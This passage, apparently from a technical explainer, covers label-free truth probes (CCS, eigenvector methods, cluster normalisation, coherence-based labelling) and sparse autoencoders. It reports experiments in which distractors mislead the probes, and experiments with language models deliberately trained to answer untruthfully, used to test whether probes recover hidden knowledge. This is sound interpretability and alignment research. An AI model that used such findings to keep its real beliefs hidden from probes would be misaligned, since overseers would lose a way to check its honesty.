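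If Alice were right about 80% of the reviews, the first component would still match her opinion in every row, and its accuracy on truth would be 80%. A researcher who saw only that number would think the component was a fairly good truth probe.

CCS tends to find the same direction. Suppose the difference within each pair is split evenly between its two halves, so that the projections are ±0.5 for truth and ±1.5 for agreement, and the probe's vector θ has length 2. Along the truth direction, the probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27, and the loss is 0.27², or about 0.07. Along the agreement direction, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is about 0.002. Both directions are perfectly consistent because each pair of probabilities sums to 1, so agreement has the lower loss only because its projections are larger.

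A longer θ would bring both losses close to zero, as the theorems suggest. But θ has limited time to grow. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, trained each probe for 1,000 passes through the data. When training stops, the more salient direction will usually have the lower loss.

### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem tested each loss by removing the other, and their results support this account. On the *comparisons* dataset, the full objective and the confidence loss alone both reached 100% accuracy, while the consistency loss alone reached 66%. Across their five datasets, removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, while removing the confidence loss lowered it by between 26 and 35.

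On film reviews, directions trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 to the first principal component of the activations, while those trained with only the consistency loss lay almost entirely outside the first few components.

The consistency loss does badly alone because it measures contradiction in absolute terms. If a pair has projections of 0.01 and 0.03 along one direction, the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.5075, which add up to 1.01, so the loss is 0.0001. If the projections along another direction are 3 and −2.6, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.069, and the loss is about 0.0005. The loss is therefore lower for the first direction, even though its projections are tiny and have the same sign.

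Schouten and Bloem argue that the better measure is relative contrast consistency, which compares the part that fails to cancel with the overall size of the projections:

r = Σ (a⁺ + a⁻)² / Σ [(a⁺)² + (a⁻)²]

The sums run over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the projections reverse exactly, 1 if the two halves are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 for the direction with tiny projections and about 0.01 for the other direction. The confidence loss is an imperfect remedy by this measure, because it favours high variance even when the intended feature is less salient.

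### Contrastive eigenproblems

This measure also removes the need for step-by-step training. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a direction n that M only stretches or flips, so that Mn = μn, where the eigenvalue μ is the stretching factor. For a symmetric matrix, the unit-length eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximises n · Mn over all unit-length directions. Standard software can compute it directly. PCA solves a problem of this kind.

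Schouten and Bloem's main version takes the difference between the two sums in r instead of their ratio:

Σ [(a⁺)² + (a⁻)²] − Σ (a⁺ + a⁻)² = −2 Σ a⁺a⁻

What remains is the consistency term from the variance decomposition, without the confidence terms. If X⁺ and X⁻ are tables with one activation per row, from the "Yes" and "No" texts respectively, the matrix is

M = −[(X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺]

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

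This fixes CRC-TPC's failure on topics. In the earlier example, the covariance between the halves was 7 for the question's topic and −1 for truth. The new scores per pair are −14 for topic and +2 for truth, so truth now ranks above topic. In Schouten and Bloem's tests at the full stop after the answer, CRC-TPC scored 56% on *comparisons* and 53% on Amazon product reviews, while the eigenvector scored 93% on both.

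The eigenvector is an exact solution, so it also needs no seed and its result is reproducible. Where CCS was reliable, the eigenvector matched it almost exactly. Where CCS varied across seeds, the eigenvector generally fell between the worst and best runs. The result can still be wrong, however, and on RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another, the eigenvector scored 50% at the answer word.

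It also doesn't solve the problem with Alice. In the worked case, the scores are 0.5 for truth and 4.5 for agreement, so the top eigenvector is again agreement. The ratio version cannot separate truth and agreement at all, because both of them, and any mixture of the two, reverse exactly and have r = 0.

A researcher can inspect the eigenvalues for signs that the pairs isolate one feature. If they do, the first eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it did for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more spread out on SNLI, and in general they were most spread out on the datasets where CCS was least reliable. Schouten and Bloem conclude that CCS varies because some datasets contain several features that reverse within pairs.

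Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a dataset about the likely cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the largest projections and found that the top eigenvector tracked how bad an outcome was. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the projection was 3.2 for the guests going hungry and about −2.3 for the guests being gracious. Both projections were close to zero when neither outcome was especially good or bad, as when someone pushed the gas pedal and either the car accelerated or its door opened. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS run.

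The researchers added no distractor here; the answers happened to differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. The eigenvalues showed two candidates, but people had to read examples to name the first and use labels to check the second. The result would not have been conclusive even if only one eigenvalue had stood out. In the worked case with Alice, the first eigenvalue is nine times the second, so a researcher might well conclude that the data isolate one feature and assume that it is truth.

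Schouten and Bloem also applied the method to statements about cities. Each statement came in four versions, such as "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan" and the negation of each. The top eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third by whether "not" was present. Each of these properties is the XOR of the other two. The eigenvectors would be perpendicular whatever the data, but the clear separation along all three supports the assumption that models represent such combinations.

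### Few truth-like features or many

Even if a search picked out only truth and features that behave like it, it could still find what people believe instead of what is true. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns guesses that current models may represent only something like what a human would call true, while a much more capable future model would also represent what the model itself takes to be true. He thinks CCS would probably find what a human would call true by default.

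Burns's proposed solution rests on three hypotheses: a future model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features, a method like CCS can list them all, and one of them will be whether the input is actually true. Picking the right one would then take only a few bits of information, which he suspects further label-free constraints could supply. He expects the list to be short because most possible features would help little on a typical question. A model might benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely need to represent whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt asked about him.

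*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports 20 accurate, perpendicular directions, which seem to be a problem for this plan. Choosing one of them takes between four and five bits, but sums of these directions are often good probes too, and choosing which of the 20 to include takes 20 bits. However, the directions may all reflect a single distinction, so there may be fewer beliefs than probes. Different seeds also led to fairly similar directions on the datasets where CCS was accurate, so the search did not pick among them at random.

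Farquhar and colleagues argue that contrast-consistent search has many features to choose from, because superposition lets a model represent a large number of them. These may include the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as superstitions, since representing what other people believe helps a model predict text. A character's beliefs can be as logically coherent as the model's own, so more consistency rules would exclude features for random words but not these beliefs.

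The two sides disagree partly because Burns is estimating how many features are active on an ordinary question, while Farquhar and colleagues are estimating how many a model can represent at all. Neither side has counted the truth-like features in a model. Superposition relies on sparse features, so a model could represent thousands of people's beliefs and still use only a few on any one question. The experiments with Alice do not directly contradict Burns, because they put her opinion in the prompt, which is the exception he allowed for. But ordinary text also has authors and characters with opinions, and a researcher may not notice whose opinions a dataset makes prominent.

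*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) provides some evidence that models encode at least one useful candidate separate from what they are trained to say. It describes language models trained to give untruthful answers in some contexts. Probes on the middle layers generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, whether or not the probes were trained with labels. This fits Burns's third hypothesis better than the view that a model's activations encode only what it is about to output. It does not show how many other candidates there are, because a probe can generalise this way if just one suitable direction is prominent enough to find.

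## Experiments in which label-free probes found something else

If label-free probes favour whatever differs most within a contrast pair, adding a prominent but irrelevant feature to the prompts should change what they find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The results below use activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, and the other models often gave similar results.

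In each experiment, the researchers compared ordinary prompts with modified ones and fitted every kind of probe with 50 seeds. They used contrast-consistent search (CCS), principal components of the pair differences (CRC-TPC), and k-means, which sorts points into two groups around two centres. A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the right answers remained readable from the activations.

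### Random words after a review

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a sentence that called the review "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

All the label-free methods judged the reviews accurately without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. CRC-TPC and k-means instead predicted which word, such as "banana", the prompt ended in. A substantial number of CCS probes predicted the word 100% of the time, while others did not, even though the probes differed only in their starting values.

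Both halves of a pair contain the same word, so the probes presumably detected it through its combination with the answer, as described above. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a crude distractor, and their next experiment used a more natural one.

### A stated opinion

The new prompts described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt gave a review, then a sentence stating Alice's opinion, which was random, and then a question asking what the reader thought. All three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time, what the CCS probes found did not depend on the random seed. T5-FLAN-XXL showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt emphasized Alice's opinion by repeating it in several sentences.

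Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have tracked only whether two words matched, not Alice's beliefs. The probes could also have tracked which answer was more likely to come next. In the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a model that predicts text well should give a higher probability to a final answer that repeats hers. Wording her opinion differently from the answers would help rule out the word match, and changing the prompt so that people usually contradict her would help rule out the explanation based on likelihood.

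The effect was weaker in smaller models. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla. CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews, but only a few of its probes predicted Alice's opinion. Most found neither her opinion nor the sentiment, so a distractor can keep a probe from finding the sentiment even when the probe doesn't find the distractor.

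### An implied opinion

In the third experiment, the task was to choose a text's topic from two options. Each prompt began with the same worked examples, in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. For companies, she gave the wrong answer and explained that she doesn't like capitalism. Because the examples never changed and Alice gave no opinion on the final text, no single word marked how she would answer. A probe could track her answer only if the model had combined her habit with the topic of the final text.

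Half of the texts were about companies. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion would be wrong about all of these and right about the rest, which is 50% accuracy overall. Choosing the sign that gave higher accuracy on the full dataset would then be arbitrary, and the probe might appear to be right about companies and wrong about everything else. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the sign using only the texts that were not about companies.

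Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies, but CCS did well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means remained accurate on companies and the other topics. The first three principal components showed four groups, divided by the correct choice and by Alice's choice, so her answers were visible in the data even where they did not affect the score.

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate about companies, a few were near chance, and none was close to the 0% that a probe following Alice would score. CRC-TPC scored 100%. They think model size most likely explains the failure to replicate, because Alice's habit was not salient in the activations they examined.

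The baseline results complicate this explanation, because the biased examples greatly changed the answers the models gave directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Companies, ordinary examples | Companies, biased examples | Other topics, ordinary examples | Other topics, biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

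With two options, 17% is far below chance, so Llama-3-8B must usually have given Alice's wrong answer. The smaller models could evidently pick up her habit, though it did not dominate the differences between the pairs. This is a good result for CCS, and a better one than the original test with absurd prefixes, because the biased examples made Mistral-7B's output less accurate while most probes on its activations stayed accurate.

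### The wording of the prompt

The fourth experiment added no distractor. Farquhar and colleagues compared three ways of asking Chinchilla whether an answer from TruthfulQA was true. The default prompt was just the question. The second began with instructions for a Professor Smith to take each question literally, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. The third kept the instructions but removed the professor. The wording came from TruthfulQA's creators, so someone might really use such a prompt.

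Accuracy was lower with the default prompt than with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. But the instructions might change what the model computes as it reads the question, in which case the probe's results should change too.

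Laurito and colleagues' version helps decide between these explanations. Their TruthfulQA results varied too much to support a conclusion, and they found many of the questions ambiguous, so they turned to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements. On Mistral-7B, CRC-TPC scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with each of the other two. CCS scored 66% with the default prompt, 73% with the instructions alone and 76% with the professor. The supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts.

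A probe trained with labels could therefore read the correct answers from the activations equally well in every case, but a search without labels found them only in some cases. The supervised probe's constant score fits a change in salience better than a change in the quality of the knowledge that the model represents, which is how Laurito and colleagues describe the result.

### Removing distractors by clustering

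Laurito and colleagues' main proposal is a repair called cluster normalisation, which subtracts the averages separately within groups of similar prompts:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Anything that reverses within the pair cancels, including truth, and anything the two texts share remains.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages. The researchers used an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
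3. Within each cluster, compute the average of the "Yes" activations and subtract it from them. Do the same for the "No" activations, and rescale both sets.
4. Fit CCS or CRC-TPC to the results as usual.

In the example with Alice, the difference within a pair was ±1 for truth and ±3 for agreement with her. Suppose clustering separates the prompts in which she likes the film from those in which she doesn't. The agreement part is then +3 for every pair in the first cluster and −3 for every pair in the second, so subtracting each cluster's average leaves 0 in both. If her opinions are random, truth still varies between +1 and −1 within each cluster, so it becomes the first principal component.

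The repair removes some or all of the truth part if the clusters correlate with truth. If Alice is right about 80% of the reviews, the truth part averages +0.6 in one cluster and −0.6 in the other, and subtracting these averages reduces its variance from 1 to 0.64. If she is always right, nothing remains. The same would happen if the algorithm sorted the reviews into positive and negative ones, which is conceivable because both texts in a pair contain the same review. Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the averages carry no information about the answer, though it seemed to hold in practice. The subtraction also fails to remove combinations of the distractor with truth.

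To check that the probes worked on new data, the researchers clustered only the training set and normalised the test set as usual. The table shows average percentage accuracy on Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with clustering | CRC-TPC | CRC-TPC with clustering | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

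This is a large improvement for CCS, although CCS remains 17 points below the supervised probe with random words. Results on five other models were broadly similar, except that clustering made results worse for Phi-2 when Alice stated her opinion. Clustering did not change the sensitivity to prompt wording, where there was no distractor to remove.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried cluster normalisation on maths problems whose prompts mentioned a professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or CRC-TPC. One plausible reason is that maths problems differ in many other ways, so the most natural clusters may be unrelated to whom the professor agrees with.

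### Cues in maths answers

That test was part of a broader set. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well label-free methods work, because they often lack a feature more salient than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text.

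Besides CCS and CRC-TPC, they also tested bootstrapped few-shot prompting and easy-to-hard generalisation. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels some examples, then relabels them several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a researcher trains a probe on a simple task with reliable labels and applies it to a harder one. Here the simple task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

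The first dataset consisted of maths problems from GSM8K. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three cues, which pointed to either solution at random:

- A sentence reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
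- One solution had extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- One solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is simply the most salient of the three cues to the model. That fits the earlier experiments, but here they infer salience from the drop in accuracy. The professor's opinion is also the only relevant cue, because in ordinary text a professor's answer is some evidence about the right answer. A model that used this evidence would lose accuracy here even if a probe read its judgement perfectly. The loss also can't all be due to label-free searching, because accuracy fell for all the methods.

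### Asking for one feature and getting another

The next two datasets already contained competing features, so they needed no artificial cue. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. The prompt asked either whether the statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing.

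When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the labels for leaning better than the labels for correctness. The same was true when the prompt asked about correctness, except for ensembles of principal components.

Something similar happened with Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The task was to label whether comments were sexually explicit, but all the methods except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The methods that failed on these datasets included easy-to-hard probes, which had learned from true labels for a different task. Such labels therefore do not protect against a salient distractor.

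### Unbalanced training data

Subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal if the same answer is correct for every training example. Canavan and colleagues tested this on single solutions to GSM8K problems, varying the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse when all the solutions were correct than when the data was balanced.

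When all the solutions were wrong, though, both did at least as well as with balanced data. By the same reasoning they should have failed, since "true" was then the wrong judgement for every example. A researcher therefore can't predict the effect of imbalance from the share of correct answers alone. One guess is that the model's activations may separate wrong solutions by degree of wrongness more than they separate correct ones, so that they still vary along the truth direction after the subtraction.

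Imbalanced training data hurt performance more on a security task. Each example was a sequence of ten commands for the command line, and the malicious ones downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used the training set scored above 0.75.

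The easy-to-hard probe is trained only on statements about larger and smaller numbers, so imbalance in the malicious-command data cannot affect its training. It scored 0.87 at finding malicious commands on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. On the 8-billion-parameter version it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data. All of these scores call for some caution because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could exploit that difference without detecting malice.

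### Questions without an answer

A useful method should also show when there is nothing to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These claims have no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would score correct solutions very high, wrong ones very low, and political claims in between.

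They measured this as the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from within the maths problems:

R = ½V_M / [½V_M + ½V_P + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

V_M and V_P are the variances of the maths and politics scores, and μ_M and μ_P are their averages. If a method treats both topics alike, R is 0.5. If V_M is 4, V_P is 1 and the averages are equal, R is 2/2.5 = 0.8. If the averages are also 4 apart, R drops to 2/6.5, or about 0.31, because the method has mainly separated maths from politics.

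No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but was just as confident about politics. CCS separated the examples largely by the dataset they came from. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing such different material is unrealistic and that it made CCS's failure more likely. A supervised probe with a target of 0.5 for political claims did well, so the activations contained the distinction.

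### Ensembles and easy labels

One possible remedy is to use many directions instead of one, because if the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next hundred. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components, and combined the probes' scores in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, so that the probes don't cancel each other out. This amplifies whatever most of the probes have in common, so if most of them respond to the professor's opinion, the ensemble will too. The other weighting method gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labelled task.

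They also used labels in the search itself by training one probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. CCS was meant to find directions that matter for the hard task, and the labels were meant to exclude those unrelated to truth. But statements about larger numbers never mention a professor, so their labels can't rule out a direction that tracks a professor's opinion.

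Ensembles and mixtures were sometimes more robust than the other methods, as the ensembles of principal components were on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests. The researchers also rescaled the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance, so that the most salient directions would not dominate the total. This made performance worse on the maths problems with the professor, so variance evidently carried some useful information along with the distractor.

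### Negated statements

If a direction tracks truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse how the statement is classified. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) for the finding that even supervised probes fail to generalise across negations. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

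Sadiekh and colleagues' own results are kinder to CCS. They applied it to 16 language models and pairs of statements about social groups, one harmful and one safe. Some pairs differed by a negation, as in "Single mothers are not responsible parents" and its opposite, and others by a looser rephrasing. With "Yes" and "No" added to each statement, every pair yields four probabilities. Writing s for the safe statement and h for the harmful one, their contradiction index is

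C = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

The first measure is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89, it is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17. If the probe accepts both statements, with s⁺ = 0.74, s⁻ = 0.26, h⁺ = 0.84 and h⁻ = 0.46, it is about 0.74. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether the probe accepts the safe statement about as strongly as it rejects the harmful one.

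As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If the probes responded only to the other words, the replacement should have changed little. In the larger models, it shifted the contradiction index by 0.32 on average and polar consistency by 0.27. Switching between negated and rephrased pairs shifted these measures by only 0.07 and 0.03. Detecting "not" would not have separated the pairs either, since about half of the statements on each side contained it.

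This is good evidence that CCS can respond to the meaning of a negation, but only in some layers. Sadiekh and colleagues restricted this comparison to cases with an accuracy of at least 62.5%. In models with two billion parameters or more, 52% of the layers reached that level and 28% reached an accuracy of 75%. In smaller models, the figures were 19% and 1.6%. The test also can't distinguish truth from social approval, because the safe statements are the ones that most people would want a model to endorse.

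### Models trained to be wrong

A fairer test of CCS needs a model that gives wrong answers even though its activations encode the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the untruthful models that lent some support to Burns's third hypothesis. They trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 versions. Each version learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice (a different Alice from the film expert) and to make a systematic mistake if it named Bob. On the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name learned to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65.

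In their main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. The probe could have learned either what is true or what the model is about to answer, because the two match for Alice but differ for Bob. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the average AUROC of a probe that had learned Bob's answers (0.53), and the ceiling was that of a probe that had learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87).

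CCS and CRC-TPC each closed 54% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.71. The best supervised probe closed 75%. Both methods used answers only to settle the sign, yet they found something that tracked the truth for Bob better than the model's own output did.

The result depended on the training data. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the label-free probes to all of Alice's and Bob's questions, CCS closed only 15% of the gap and CRC-TPC 36%. On sentiment, CCS fell from 93% to 28%. This is probably because what the named character would answer also reverses within each pair. In the mixed data, that answer differs from the truth on the questions Bob gets wrong, so a probe can find it instead of the truth. Using only Alice's easy questions avoids this problem, but to select them a researcher has to know which questions are easy and when the model can be trusted, and that knowledge partly substitutes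 for labels.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues obtained the best results so far mentioned without labels, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, does not use activations at all. It searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds easy to predict from one another, and then uses those labels to prompt or train the model. The score of a set D is

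U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the probability that the model gives label yᵢ for example xᵢ after seeing the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to a maths problem correct, and α sets the balance between the two. Four labels that each have a probability of 0.9 contribute 4 log 0.9 = −0.42 in total before weighting, while four with a probability of 0.5 contribute −2.77. The first set is better because one consistent idea seems to explain all its labels.

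Checking every possible set of labels would take too long. The algorithm instead starts from about eight random labels, picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores helps it escape from a poor start. Even starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

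On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the method came within about one percentage point of training on the correct labels, which gave 78.1% and 92.0%. On judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on human labels and 53.0% for CCS. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on the method's labels. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, though a reward model did the judging. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

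One task was designed to be impossible. In each pair of poems, the better one was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with good poetry. CCS also needs the concept to be salient to the model. If it isn't, the researcher will get labels for some other concept.

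Wen and colleagues believe that mutual predictability overcomes the problem of distractors that Farquhar and colleagues identified, but the evidence is thin. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead of Wen's method, because earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. Bootstrapped prompting was the only method that resisted toxicity on Civil Comments, but it too followed political leaning on LIAR. The score U(D) also offers no obvious protection against labels that always agree with the professor, since they would be easy to predict from one another and would never mark two different answers correct.

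## How sparse autoencoders learn and name features

Contrast-consistent search returns a single direction, so if it finds a distractor, the researcher misses the feature she wanted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions. Alice's opinion and the sentiment of a review could each have an entry, and neither would have to be the most prominent. Nobody has to build contrast pairs or name a concept before training, but the hard part comes afterward, when someone has to work out what thousands or millions of entries mean and which of them matter.

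Papers on sparse autoencoders usually call these entries features. "Latent" is a safer term because the entries come from training the autoencoder, and the network being studied may not represent any matching property.

### Taking an activation apart and rebuilding it

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is a direction. The encoder projects x onto it and adds an offset from b_enc, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A latent is therefore either inactive, at zero, or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

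x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, the direction it adds when active. Apart from the constant b_dec, the formula is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes. Researchers hope the decoder vectors will point in the same directions as the network's own features.

The network stays fixed while training adjusts the encoder and decoder on activations from a large body of text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of this loss:

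L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose a dictionary has three decoder vectors of length 1, namely (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). There are two simple ways to rebuild it exactly:

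- 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8
- 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with an L1 cost of 2

The reconstruction error is zero both times, so the penalty decides, and the third latent wins.

A latent along (0.6, 0.8) is correct if the network has a feature in that direction. But the network might have only the first two features, and if they occur together at these strengths often enough, a latent for the combination still lowers the loss. Locatello and colleagues showed that data alone cannot separate real factors from blended ones in their setting. Here, the sparsity penalty decides between them by favoring the sparser description, but the network doesn't necessarily use that one.

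### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The encoder makes a single pass, without comparing possible reconstructions as we just did. If its rows equal the decoder vectors, the three projections are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All are positive, so with no offset all three latents are active and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice what it should be. An offset of −1.7 sets the first two latents to zero but also reduces the third from 2 to 0.3.

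Training can make up for this with larger encoder weights, but the L1 penalty also pushes activity down by itself, a bias called shrinkage. If the third latent has strength c and λ is 0.4, the loss is (2 − c)² + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1.8. The SAE understates the latent's strength because lowering c from 2 to 1.8 reduces the penalty by 0.08 and adds only 0.04 to the squared error.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. With k = 1, the third latent stays at its full strength of 2 and the others go to zero. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly, but every token, whether a comma or the last word of a dense argument, then gets the same number.

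BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each input separately. Suppose the encoder's values are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 for one input and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for another. TopK with k = 2 keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both inputs, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity, but it did not directly test whether people could interpret the latents.

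JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.8 in the worked example, only the third latent stays active, again at its full value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. The penalties for the two reconstructions above are then 2 and 1 instead of 2.8 and 2, and shrinking a latent that stays active does not lower the penalty.

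A count is hard to train on because a slight change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so there is no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate gradient instead. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than TopK SAEs at a given sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose JumpReLU for their dictionaries of the Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly better than TopK and other designs. JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

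These engineering choices are also assumptions about the network. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK in effect applies a separate sparsity penalty to each input, while BatchTopK applies one penalty across the whole batch. TopK keeps the same number of features for every input, so if a network represents five features on one token and fifty on another, TopK must add spurious features to the first or omit real ones from the second.

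Researchers have no direct way to check whether a sparse autoencoder balances reconstruction error against sparsity well. Templeton and colleagues write that it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective would be. They found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to be easier to interpret, and used the loss as a proxy for interpretability.

### Salience comes back as frequency

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so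 only about 12 million were in use.

A dictionary can include some of the less salient features, but not all of them. Training favors latents that reduce error over the whole training set, and a latent for a rare concept can reduce error only on the few examples where that concept appears. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

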